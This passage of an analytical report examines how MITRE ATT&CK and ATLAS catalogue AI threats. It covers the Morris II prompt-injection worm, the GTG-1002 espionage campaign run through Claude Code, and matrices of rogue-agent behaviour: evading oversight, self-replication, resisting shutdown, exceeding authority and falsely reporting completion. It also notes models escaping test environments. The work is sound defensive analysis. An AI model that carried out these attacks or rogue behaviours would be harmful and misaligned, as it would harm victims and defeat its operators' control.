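Reconnaissance comes after entry here, but first in the Lockheed Martin chain. An attacker who plants text on a website may not know which application will read it, so the text can instruct the model to gather information about the application.

The Morris II worm, a demonstration from March 2024, went through five stages. An email carried a malicious prompt into an AI email assistant, and a role-playing trick overcame the model's restrictions. The email stayed in the mailbox, where the assistant could retrieve it again. The prompt made the assistant steal data and copy the prompt into outgoing messages, which infected other people's assistants. If the first email gets past a filter, a defender can still stop the worm by detecting outgoing messages that repeat incoming text, or by limiting what the assistant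 may send.

This argument is stronger now that complete prevention looks unlikely. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both publicly acknowledged since late 2025 that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. Defenders should therefore expect some injections to succeed and limit what an attacker can do afterward.

The evidence that attacks are becoming longer is weaker. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of 12 in 2024 and 15 of 21 in 2025 and early 2026. No case reached more than five. These are prominent cases, mostly demonstrations, rather than a sample of what attackers do. The stage counts also depend on generous labeling. Every case includes the first and last stages, and nearly all include privilege escalation, even where the product only retrieved a document automatically.

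Brodt and colleagues concede that attackers may skip or combine stages, so their chain has the same limitation as the Lockheed Martin chain it is based on. But it includes one firm dependency that the ATLAS matrix lacks. An attacker can keep sending an application new orders only if the attacker's original instructions persist, so removing those instructions also ends the attacker's control.

### How much one cell can hold

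An attacker can word a prompt injection in an unlimited number of ways, but ATLAS puts them all under one technique, LLM Prompt Injection, which has three sub-techniques. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In indirect injection, the application picks it up from a web page or document. In triggered injection, the text takes effect when a later event occurs. The sub-techniques classify injections by how the text reaches the model and when it takes effect, but they don't cover its content, which a filter has to recognize.

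Damianakis and Psounis calculate how many texts are possible. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible texts 50 tokens long is

100,000^50 = 10^250

No one could test them all. The figure overstates the problem, however, because nearly all of these texts are gibberish. Damianakis and Psounis argue that working injections follow a fairly small number of strategies, and they sort them by what each one changes in the injected text:

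- the instruction itself
- its apparent source, for example by making it look like a message from the system
- how easily an inspector can read it
- the reason it gives for complying
- the situation or role it describes
- the form of response it asks for

They also merged 20 public data sets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions and labeled thousands of them. Most attacks combined several techniques, though from only a few of the six classes. Widely used tests of agents covered only part of the range, and attackers in a competition that let them adapt to the defenses favored classes that the tests neglected. A developer could therefore pass a standard test, mark prompt injection as covered, and still be exposed to the attacks that adaptive attackers favor.

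ATT&CK has a milder version of this problem, since one rule can color the cell for a technique with many procedures. But some ATT&CK techniques include an action the attacker cannot avoid. An intruder who copies passwords from the memory of the Windows login process has to read that memory, whatever program they use. The text of a prompt injection has no known unavoidable element, since the attacker can change the wording, the language and the pretext. The action that follows the injection is easier to recognize, because an agent that leaks data still has to send it somewhere. Defenders will probably get more from the ATLAS entries on tools, configuration and credentials than from trying to fill in the cell for prompt injection.

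The six classes may also be incomplete. Damianakis and Psounis present the classes' coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove, and they have published criteria for adding or removing a class. Their scheme leaves out images and sounds that manipulate a model without containing readable instructions.

### Agents without an adversary

Every tactic in ATLAS is an adversary's goal, and in each technique for agents the adversary attacks or uses the agent. MITRE's *AI Agent* entry, for example, covers taking over an agent on the victim's computer and giving it orders. ATLAS therefore suits hijacked agents well and covers some misused ones, but a rogue agent has no natural place in the catalog because it has no adversary behind it.

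The closest entry is MITRE's *Deploy AI Agent*, in which an attacker starts an agent inside the victim's systems and lets it work out how to reach the attacker's goals. MITRE notes that the agent's autonomy "also represents a loss of control for the adversary". MITRE therefore recognizes that an agent may act against the wishes of whoever launched it, but treats this as a problem for the attacker.

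An analyst could still use individual ATLAS techniques. Suppose a programming agent edits its own settings to remove an approval step that was slowing it down. The action matches Modify AI Agent Configuration, but MITRE wrote that entry about changes made by an adversary. Many ATLAS mitigations are also meant for harmful instructions that come from outside. For instance, blocking tool use after an agent reads untrusted data would not have stopped this agent, which was working on its operator's own task.

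## AI-assisted intrusions recorded in ATT&amp;CK

An intrusion into an ordinary office network belongs in ATT&CK even when the attacker uses an AI agent, because the victim may have no AI systems to attack. MITRE records such intrusions as campaigns. The best documented is C0062, a September 2025 espionage operation in which a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

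### The campaign of September 2025

The main public account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, while MITRE describes only a likely link to China. The attackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned the accounts it identified and notified victims and authorities.

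The attackers had built a framework that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to other software, to let Claude Code run network scanners, password crackers and similar programs, most of them open source. The framework assigned tasks to several copies of Claude Code, tracked what each had found and moved the operation from one phase to the next. Anthropic found little custom malware, and the attackers had mostly written code to connect existing tools.

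Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the number of requests and their pace, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person typing. It does not publish the task count behind the percentage. In one of the report's two timed examples, the agent took 1 to 4 hours to get from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, and the operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing. In the other, the agent spent 2 to 6 hours extracting a database and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. The operator's share of the time was therefore about 1% to 14%. These times exclude the work of building the framework and choosing targets.

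The agent also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, though it was judging the models of 2025.

### The ATT&CK entry, tactic by tactic

MITRE's entry lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques in alphabetical order. The table below groups them by tactic. Most of the last column comes from Anthropic's report, because MITRE says little about who decided what.

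| Tactic | What the agent did | What people did or decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanned the target's internet addresses, looked for vulnerabilities, mapped the network and listed the software on its machines | Chose the target |
| Resource Development | Researched a flaw in a web server, wrote an exploit for it and documented each phase of the attack | Obtained Claude Code and the hacking tools, and ran the servers |
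| Initial Access | Used the exploit to get in | Read the agent's report and approved the exploitation |
| Credential Access | Copied authentication certificates from configuration files | Reviewed the harvested credentials |
| Several tactics, under Valid Accounts | Tried the stolen credentials on internal systems to find out what each one opened | Authorized their use, and access to especially sensitive systems |
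| Discovery | Found internal services, databases and administrators' pages, and picked out accounts with high privileges | No decision reported |
| Persistence | Created a backdoor account | No decision reported |
| Collection | Queried databases, gathered files and stored the results for removal | No decision reported |
| Exfiltration | Summarized the collected data | Approved what to take |

A later analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), reports that the web server had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make the server send requests to systems that only the server can reach. The agent used the flaw to reach the victim's internal cloud systems, collected login keys there and used them to move to further machines. It adapted when it came across systems that its operators had not anticipated. A person directed the final download.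 Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, take this to mean that the operators kept the consequential decisions for themselves.

Most of this division of labor is missing from MITRE's entry. MITRE mentions Claude Code in 23 of the 26 rows, usually with the phrase "the adversary used Claude Code to" followed by the action. Only two rows indicate whether a person took part in the decision. In one, data was collected without human direction, and in the other, the adversary approved the exfiltration. A network scan is assigned the same technique whether the operator asked for it or the agent decided on it.

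The Anthropic analysts also mapped the campaign to ATT&CK and found 30 techniques under 13 of the 14 tactics that the Enterprise matrix had at the time. MITRE's 26 rows amount to 22 techniques if sub-techniques are counted with their parents, and they cover ten tactics only if Valid Accounts counts toward all four of its tactics. The Anthropic list includes three techniques that MITRE's does not: logging in to other machines over SSH, exploiting remote services, and archiving collected data. The first two are forms of lateral movement, which MITRE mentions in its summary of the campaign but does not include in its rows.

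Different evidence probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic could examine the accounts, whereas MITRE relied on published reports and tells its analysts not to fill in steps that a report leaves out. MITRE may have broken this rule once, when it filed the attackers' servers under Compromise Infrastructure, which is for machines taken over from someone else. Anthropic's report mentions only dedicated servers for penetration testing and doesn't say how the attackers got them.

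### The missing indicators

Security researchers criticized Anthropic for omitting technical indicators from its report, such as the attackers' file hashes, IP addresses or domain names. Companies therefore cannot search their logs for these traces to find out whether they were among the 30 targets, and outsiders cannot use them to check the attribution to China or connect the operation to a known group.

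File hashes would have helped little in this case, because the attackers used common tools that legitimate testers also use. IP addresses would have been more useful. They sit near the base of Bianco's Pyramid of Pain because attackers can change them easily, but the complaint was partly about recognizing an attack that had already happened, and an old address is good evidence of that. Anthropic says it shared information with affected organizations, authorities and industry partners. This may have helped the known victims, but it left out anyone Anthropic had not identified.

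The gap carries over into MITRE's entry. A typical row records that the adversary scanned infrastructure to identify potential vulnerabilities, but omits the commands, the tool settings and the traces they left. That is enough detail to assign a technique, but not to write a detection rule for this group. The rows also all come from a single source, so having many of them is no further evidence that the events happened as Anthropic described.

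### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

In June 2026, Guru and colleagues published a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts than this during the year, but the study includes only those with enough detail about their activity to map it to ATT&CK.

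Anthropic wrote a summary of each account's activity. The analysts then extracted the tactics, techniques and procedures from the summary and matched them to version 18 of the catalog. This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques and sub-techniques. The Enterprise matrix accounted for 99% of the observations, and the matrix for mobile phones accounted for the rest. The median account used AI for 16 techniques.

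| What the account used AI for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a local system | 55.9% |
| Impairing defenses | 54.9% |
| Injecting code into a legitimate program | 30.3% |
| Moving through a network | 6.5% |

Attackers thus used the model mainly to prepare. They seldom asked for help with work inside a victim's network, where they would have to react to what they found. Some common attacks on office networks and cloud services also appeared less often than the analysts expected from real intrusions. The pattern shifted slightly between the first and second halves of the year. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and automated exfiltration by 6.2%, while capability development fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

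These figures describe requests to one company's models. An attacker who wrote malware with Claude and then broke in by hand would appear in the data only as a malware author, so rare use of AI for lateral movement does not mean that lateral movement itself was rare. The study also leaves out attackers whom Anthropic failed to notice and those who asked only a few vague questions, which gave too little detail. Verizon's 2026 breach report found a similar median of 15 techniques, but Anthropic supplied the first 11 months of its data for that report, so the two results are not independent.

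### A risk score that adds

The analysts gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which they call the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES). It is the sum of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points: how clear the intent is, how skilled the person seems, what other intelligence suggests and how the account tries to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the person's prompts and use of tools.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points: how much the model can contribute to the harm, and how risky the interface is. Programming interfaces and agents such as Claude Code score highest, because they can automate actions.
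- Impact, up to 30 points: the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Risk analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any one of them is zero. This works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing one of these factors fails. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, including those with a factor missing. They give two examples that multiplying would score as zero. A beginner experimenting with an agent might produce a working exploit that spreads by itself, without intending any harm. Another person might intend harm and build working malware, but leave no evidence of a victim.

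The made-up scores below show the difference. The last column multiplies the three parts, each taken as a fraction of its maximum, and rescales the result to 100:

product = 100 × (threat ÷ 35) × (vulnerability ÷ 35) × (impact ÷ 30)

| Imaginary account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental exploit | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Malware author without a known victim | 30 | 28 | 0 | 58 | 0 |
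| Middling on everything | 18 | 18 | 15 | 51 | 13 |

Adding keeps the first two accounts visible, but it also gives three very different accounts nearly the same score, so an investigator has to look at the parts to interpret the total. The malware author's zero depends on treating "no known victim" as "no impact". An analyst who multiplied could instead enter a modest estimate for the unknown impact, and the product would no longer be zero. Guru and colleagues accept that their score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

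The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The analysts concede that better detection may explain some of the increase. Because the score is a sum of evidence, it can rise when investigators collect more evidence about each account, even if the behavior stays the same.

### What set the high scorers apart

The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score (0.27) and explains about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07). Skill is part of the score, so the analysts removed it from the score before comparing the two, and again found a weak correlation (0.28). Removing skill barely changed the ranking of the accounts.

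Using AI for lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score. The 54 accounts that did so averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest scorers were also three to five times as likely as the rest to use AI for remote logins, credential dumping and a few other tasks inside a network.

Some of this may be circular, because accounts that use a technique that adds points will tend to have higher scores. Guru and colleagues say their scoring gives the highest risk weight to activities such as lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells (small programs that give an intruder remote control of a web server). The analysts removed skill from the score when they tested skill, but they report no such test for lateral movement. The result may still be right, since an intruder already inside a network is closer to doing damage than someone writing malware at home.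 An independent measure of harm, such as confirmed losses, would test it better.

GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. It used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, but dozens of accounts with medium scores had similar profiles, and several with low scores used more than 30. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group stood out because of orchestration. Its framework let an agent link techniques into a whole operation and decide what to do next, which a table of technique counts does not show.

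The analysts are right about the table. Two accounts can have the same 30 techniques, one because a person asked 30 separate questions and the other because an agent carried out an intrusion from start to finish. The data support the rest of the explanation less well. GTG-1002 also had state backing, clear intent and confirmed victims in government, all of which raise the score. The score doesn't measure autonomy separately, apart from points for the interface, and 80% of the accounts used Claude Code. To separate orchestration from the other causes, the analysts would need to compare groups with similar aims, resources and success, some of which used autonomous agents and some of which did not, but they have only one extreme case.

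### Why every observation fitted

All 13,873 observations matched an entry in ATT&CK. The method would have produced the same result with a catalog full of gaps, so this is not strong evidence that ATT&CK is complete, even for the ways people misused AI during that year.

Suppose a summary describes someone using an agent to write a keylogger, scan a network and choose which machine to attack next. An analyst looking for ATT&CK techniques records the first as malware development and the second as active scanning, but records nothing for the third because it has no entry. Actions without an entry aren't counted in the total, so the analyst reports a match of 100% based on only two of the three actions.

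An analyst can also fit an unfamiliar action into the nearest category. In its entry for C0062, MITRE filed the agent's notes on its own attack, including the credentials and exploits it had found, under Generate Content. The technique's text, as reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives the uses for such content as phishing, social engineering, financial theft and setting up accounts. Notes that help an agent resume its work the next day serve none of these purposes. In another entry, MITRE recorded under Search Open Technical Databases that APT28 had used language models to help develop and deploy scripts, although that is not a database search.

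Guru and colleagues matched every observation in their data to version 18 of ATT&CK. By the time they published, MITRE had released version 19, which added a technique for asking AI services about potential targets. The 100% match could not have revealed this gap in version 18, which MITRE's editors considered worth filling.

Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK is incomplete and name three behaviors it has no entry for: autonomous orchestration of a whole attack, decisions by an AI about where to go next in a network, and execution directed by an AI with no human intervention. They noticed these by reading about the cases, since observations mapped to ATT&CK entries could not include behaviors without one.

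A fairer test would begin without the catalog. One group of analysts would divide the summaries into separate actions, described in plain language. A second group would then look for a technique matching each action, with "no entry" as a permitted answer. At least two people would classify each action independently so that the researchers could measure how often they agreed. The share of actions without an entry would help show how much the catalog leaves out, but it would not count actions missing from the summaries. Some actions might also match a technique so broad that the label would reveal little about them.

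### What Anthropic and CISA are counting

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories that cut across the matrix and cover agentic and autonomous behavior linking several techniques. Anthropic was discussing the catalog's development with MITRE when the study appeared.

Almost six months later, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) seems to have taken the opposite view. Its November 30 alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), concerns software such as ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike that uses language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the alert, the frameworks "do not change the tactics, techniques, and procedures" that attackers use, or the vulnerabilities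 they target, but they let attackers work faster, reach more organizations and try a greater variety of paths.

Many in the industry agree. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Roy Katmor of Orchid Security says AI has changed the economics, speed and scale of break-ins but has not fundamentally changed how they happen, and Darren Guccione of Keeper Security says the entry points are the same. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from research released around the Black Hat security conference in August. Most of these people sell or advise on existing defenses, so they have some interest in saying those defenses still apply. But the Anthropic study also supports their view, since the most common techniques hardly changed over the year it covered.

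CISA's alert and the Anthropic study are compatible because they look at different things. CISA looks at kinds of action. When an agent scans a network, exploits a web server and logs in with a stolen key, the victim sees three familiar actions, and the advice for each is the same as before. Anthropic looks at who or what chose the actions and how one led to the next, which it can see because the prompts and the agent's replies pass through its systems. An intrusion can therefore use only known techniques and still be organized in a way that ATT&CK cannot record.

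CISA's claim is too broad when applied to procedures, because running a scanner through an AI agent is a different procedure from running it by hand. MITRE's entry for C0062 consists largely of procedures run through an agent. The claim holds better for tactics and techniques. CISA presents it as a summary of its experience but does not publish the incidents or list the techniques in them, so readers cannot check whether its responders came across actions that were hard to classify.

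There is still disagreement over what belongs in the catalog. The argument against adding a technique for orchestration is that a technique is a way of achieving a tactic, and orchestration is not tied to any one tactic. It could serve credential theft, data theft or destruction equally well. Putting it in a cell of the matrix would confuse how an attack is organized with the steps in it, and analysts can already describe that organization in the text of a campaign or diagram it in MITRE's Attack Flow format. This is presumably why Guru and colleagues ask for cross-cutting categories rather than another cell.

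The argument for an entry is that people search and count by entries. It is hard to find every campaign in which an agent chose its own next step if only descriptive text records this. Speed also affects defense, and CISA recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity and for disabled security tools. A burst is a sign of automation whichever techniques the attacker uses, so a detection rule for bursts has no obvious place on a coverage map. Such a rule would also flag ordinary scripts and miss an agent whose operator had slowed it down.

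An entry for orchestration would probably help AI companies more than victims. A company that runs the model can look for an agent that plans and carries out many steps without its user, and Anthropic is developing signals to detect this. The victim's logs show the steps, but often not whether a person or a model chose them. MITRE could still add orchestration, because ATT&CK already includes preparation that victims never see.

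### AI in versions 19 and 20

Before 2026, ATT&CK already had a sub-technique called Artificial Intelligence, listed under Obtain Capabilities alongside malware and stolen certificates. It covers getting access to a language model, and MITRE uses it in C0062 to record the attackers' access to Claude Code.

Version 19, released in April 2026, added a technique for using that access before a break-in. In MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026), an attacker asks a public AI service to find and combine information about people or organizations, such as staff lists, business partners or the technology a company uses. MITRE placed the technique under Reconnaissance and cited two groups that have used it. APT42 used language models to look for official email addresses and build lists of targets, and Kimsuky used them to identify think tanks, government bodies and experts to send deceptive emails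 to. MITRE acknowledges that the technique is hard to prevent or detect because most of it happens where the target cannot see it, and advises concentrating on later stages, such as the break-in itself.

The Generate Content technique covers material for deceiving people, which attackers may write themselves, buy or produce with AI. MITRE went beyond this definition when it used the technique for the agent's notes in C0062. The technique excludes malicious code, which belongs under other techniques. A fraudulent email gets the same label whether a person or a model wrote it, which is close to CISA's approach.

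Version 20 of ATT&CK, from October 2026, added a campaign for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. MITRE describes the version's additions to the Enterprise matrix as including both "AI-focused and AI-enabled" techniques. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, marks Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection as new techniques under Execution, the tactic for running malicious code or commands.

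MITRE had already listed prompt injection in ATLAS, where it accepts laboratory demonstrations. It has since added this attack on AI systems to ATT&CK, which generally requires evidence of real use, alongside long-established ways of running code. An analyst can now use one matrix to record an intruder who hijacks a company's agent and then steals passwords with ordinary tools.

The two prompt injection techniques cover attacks on agents, and the two from April cover attackers' use of AI to obtain information or text. None of the four covers an agent that chooses the next step of an intrusion itself, which is what Guru and colleagues found distinctive about GTG-1002.

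## Matrices for agents that act against their operators

ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what an adversary does, so neither has a natural place for a rogue agent. The closest human equivalent is the insider, an employee or contractor who harms the organization they work for. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began adapting ATT&CK to insiders in 2022, and two matrices from 2026 apply a similar idea to AI agents.

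### The insider precedent

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collected the cases for its *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures) from organizations in healthcare, finance, technology and other industries. These organizations reviewed their own case files on insiders and labeled each action with an ATT&CK technique, or proposed a new technique if none fitted. CrowdStrike contributed much of the initial data, according to Jon Baker, the center's research director.

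The first version had 31 techniques and 20 sub-techniques, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *More threat informed in more ways with more defenders* (2024). An expansion in March 2024 brought the totals to 47 techniques and 29 sub-techniques, with 36 mitigations (Sundar, 2024). It was then about an eighth the size of ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix.

The center included only actions that insiders had actually taken. It argued that security teams pay too much attention to famous cases such as Edward Snowden's and overlook mundane actions that do as much damage. The first version covered only what insiders did on computer systems, and the second added measurable facts about the person, which Sundar calls observable human indicators. This was a step toward following Patrick Reidy's advice to use what the personnel department knows. The center left out motive and wrote the entries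 for the staff who monitor computer systems.

Insiders are hard to catalog because they have legitimate access and most of their harmful actions look like ordinary work. A salesperson might download the customer list on Monday to call customers and on Friday to take it to a new employer. Both downloads would leave the same record and fit the same catalog entry, such as "downloads customer data". The collection also covers only actions that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls "detected and documented", so its coverage is probably weakest for the insiders who were hardest to detect.

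Agents are in some respects easier to monitor and restrict than employees. An operator can record every command an agent runs and give it new, narrower permissions for each task, which few employees would accept. But organizations had years of case files on insiders before they built a catalog of insider behavior, and there were very few cases of rogue agents to collect until the summer of 2026.

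### The Loss of Control matrix

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI*, published in April 2026, treats the rogue agent as an intelligent insider. Its author had led cybersecurity at a growing company and had no formal education in AI safety. The matrix follows ATT&CK's layout, and its steps lead toward one outcome, an agent running copies of itself on computers that nobody monitors.

The author makes three assumptions about the agent:

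- It is misaligned enough to pursue goals that conflict with its developer's intent, such as replicating itself or resisting shutdown. How it came to have those goals is out of scope.
- It may start with any set of permissions, tools and network connections. Each technique applies only if the agent has the access that the technique requires.
- It is capable enough to carry out the techniques, which puts it at or beyond the level of the best current models.

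The paper deliberately leaves the developer's security measures vague, and they could range from basic access controls to defenses against hostile states. A defender can use the matrix to plan for a rogue agent. It is less useful for deciding whether an agent that behaved oddly was rogue, because the paper assumes from the start that the agent has conflicting goals.

Each entry has six fields: the tactic, the technique, a capability level, a short description of what agents can currently do, the evidence, and possible mitigations. For example, the technique Organisational Knowledge Collection belongs to the tactic Resource Acquisition and covers an agent that gathers private information from a company's internal platforms. Its mitigations include giving each account only the access it needs and using software to monitor for unusual data access.

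The capability level is one of four grades. Full means that agents have completed the technique from start to finish, and Partial means that they have performed part of it. Theoretical means that someone has proposed it in the literature, and Proposed means that the idea is the author's own. The 25 entries divide as follows:

| Tactic | The agent's goal | Full | Partial | Theoretical | Proposed |
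|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Learn about itself, its surroundings and its overseers | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Defence Evasion | Get past logs, safety filters or human oversight | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Resource Acquisition | Obtain money, computing power, information or human help | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Exfiltration | Copy valuable data, or the files that make up the model, to outside machines | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
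| Replication | Run copies of itself on new machines | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Persistence | Keep operating despite attempts to stop it | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | | 4 | 15 | 2 | 4 |

All four entries graded Full cite GTG-1002's espionage campaign, a case of misuse in which people chose the targets and directed the agent. The campaign shows that an agent can find credentials and extract data when someone wants it to, but not that any agent has done so against its operator's wishes. These grades therefore measure ability, whereas the maturity grades in ATLAS depend on whether anyone has used a technique in a real attack.

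The grades are inconsistent. Command and Control is graded Partial although agents showed "near-zero success" at setting it up, while Recursive Replication, in which each copy can make further copies, is graded Theoretical with scores near 0%. A defender who sorts the matrix by grade would rank Command and Control well above Recursive Replication on almost the same evidence.

There is less evidence toward the end of the sequence, and the author invented four of the seven Persistence techniques. MITRE would probably leave those four out of ATT&CK. A catalog meant to prepare people for something that has not happened yet has to include some guesses, and readers can identify them by their grade.

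The list of goals has a larger gap, since none of the six tactics covers damage such as destroying data or sabotaging a project. The matrix was designed to trace a path toward self-replication, so it has no tactic for an agent that wrecks its operator's database but never tries to copy itself. ATT&CK also lacked a tactic for damage until MITRE added Impact.

The author's main practical conclusion is that developers should agree on joint emergency procedures with cloud providers in advance. A developer can respond to Discovery and Defence Evasion with its own controls, but once copies of the agent run on someone else's machines, only the owners of those machines can see them and shut them down.

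### Grades overtaken by events

Most of the tests behind the matrix date from 2023 to 2025, although the entry on resisting shutdown also cites two from 2026. At least eight of the 25 entries rely partly on RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests that measures whether models can replicate themselves, so repeating it with current models could change about a third of the matrix. The author expects current models to do much better than the cited results and recommends reassessing every entry after each major release.

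Some of the matrix's grades are now out of date. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 and hacked real organizations. The matrix grades escape from containment as Partial, on evidence that models could take the first steps but could not defeat layered defenses. Under the matrix's definition, the grade should now be Full, since models have gone all the way from a test environment to an outside victim. The escapes do not settle whether models can defeat layered defenses. According to cybersecurity experts, the test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring.

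The description in the entry on spreading to other machines also needs an update. It describes models as struggling to run code on remote computers without help. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic rated this and the other cases in the report as much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The grade of Partial can stay, because running commands on one server falls far short of spreading through a network.

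Anyone may use and correct the matrix, so updates like these are easy to make. Publishing it could also do harm, because developers train models on text from the internet. A model could learn the listed methods, or learn to expect that AI agents behave this way and imitate the behavior described.

An entry that names a technique in two sentences and cites public research probably adds little risk by describing the method, and its mitigations help defenders. The risk that models will imitate the behavior they read about is harder to dismiss, since imitation would not depend on the text containing anything secret. Keeping descriptions general, as this catalog mostly does, limits the first risk but not the second. Developers can filter such catalogs out of their training data, but an agent with a browser can still find them while it works. Researchers could test for imitation directly by training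 two otherwise identical models, one with the catalog and one without, and comparing how often each does what the catalog describes.

### ATX-1: failures instead of goals

In 2026, Google DeepMind also published a taxonomy of rogue AI behavior built on ATT&CK. AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026) keeps the layout of ATT&CK but does not assume an enemy. It covers agents that do harm without malicious intent, because they can do more than anyone has authorized them to do. Its standard example is an agent that has access to someone's email and deletes messages it had no authority to delete. Nobody has attacked the agent, and the delete function works as designed.

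ATX-1 separates capability, which is what the agent's tools and permissions let it do, from authority, which is what a particular person has allowed it to do, for a particular purpose and time. The matrix has ten "tactics", which the AEGIS Initiative defines as classes of failure rather than goals:

| Class of failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Authority Boundary Violation | The agent obeys someone not entitled to give the order, or exceeds its own authority |
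| Disproportionate Execution | It does far more harm than the task could justify |
| Resource Exhaustion | It uses computing power or storage without limit |
| Unauthorized Disclosure | It gives information to someone who should not have it |
| Identity and Authority Confusion | It mistakes who is giving the instruction |
| Governance State Corruption | Someone, or the agent itself, changes its rules without permission |
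| Cross-Agent Propagation | It picks up unsafe settings or practices from another agent |
| False Completion Reporting | It reports work as finished when it is not |
| Provider Constraint Opacity | Limits set by the AI provider cause failures that nobody reports |
| Act Beyond Governance Interpretation | Control software approves an action but misjudges its effect |

An analyst can apply most of these classes without guessing the agent's intent. The AEGIS Initiative supplies a question about the incident for each class. For False Completion Reporting, the analyst asks whether the agent checked the outcome before reporting success, and can often find the answer in a log.

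The first nine classes come from *Agents of Chaos*, a February 2026 study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks with working agents and documented 11 kinds of failure. The AEGIS Initiative found the tenth in March while attacking its own control software. ATX-1 is therefore based on things agents did, which is better evidence than most of the Loss of Control matrix has, but nearly all of that evidence comes from one short study. The AEGIS Initiative maps the techniques to protective measures in its own control system, so it has some interest in describing the problem as a lack of such controls.

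The document is inconsistent in places. It gives the number of techniques as 29 but describes only 24, of which 20 are original and four were added later. The 29 may be a mistake, because the latest version added 29 sub-techniques. One of the 11 cases involves an agent that was hijacked through a forged claim of authority and sent mass messages, although the AEGIS Initiative writes that there is no external adversary. Elsewhere in the text, the ninth class is called "Evade Detection or Oversight", which implies intent, although ATX-1 was meant to do without it.

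Recorded AI failures seldom involve an attacker. Brennen (2026), of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% of which were unintentional. The figure supports the decision to catalog harm that no attacker caused, but it is weak evidence about agents, because the incidents predate them and the examples of unintentional failures include discrimination and user error. Attacks may also have gone unreported more often than accidents.

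### Does a rogue agent have tactics?

Analysts use the tactics in ATT&CK to predict an intruder's next step, but the prediction may fail for an agent. For example, a programming agent that finds a password while investigating a failed test might use it to get the test running and then stop. Filing the action under Discovery in the Loss of Control matrix places the agent at the start of a path toward self-replication that it may have no tendency to follow.

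One reply is that a tactic can describe what a step accomplishes, whatever the agent "wants". Finding a password gives an agent more access whether or not the agent plans to use it. The insider knowledge base takes roughly this approach, leaving out motive but still sorting actions under ATT&CK's tactics. This reading makes the label easier to apply but loses some of its predictive value, which was the reason for having tactics.

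The agent's intent also affects which response is appropriate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides manageable cases of lost control into accidental ones, which call for automatic circuit breakers that stop the system as soon as it crosses a limit, and adversarial ones, which call for measures that escalate in steps. A responder with only an ATX-1 label would not know which response applies. In the first minutes of an incident, though, responders often don't know the agent's intent whatever scheme they use, and stopping the agent is sensible either way.

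Analysts could label the action by its effect and record evidence about intent separately. Useful evidence would include the agent's instructions, what it wrote while reasoning, whether it concealed what it had done, and whether it tried again after someone corrected it. With enough incidents recorded this way, researchers could check whether tactics predict agents' behavior, for example whether an agent that has collected a password outside its task is more likely than others to try to leave its test environment. If it is not, the order of the tactics describes little more than one scenario.

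### The US guidance on control incidents

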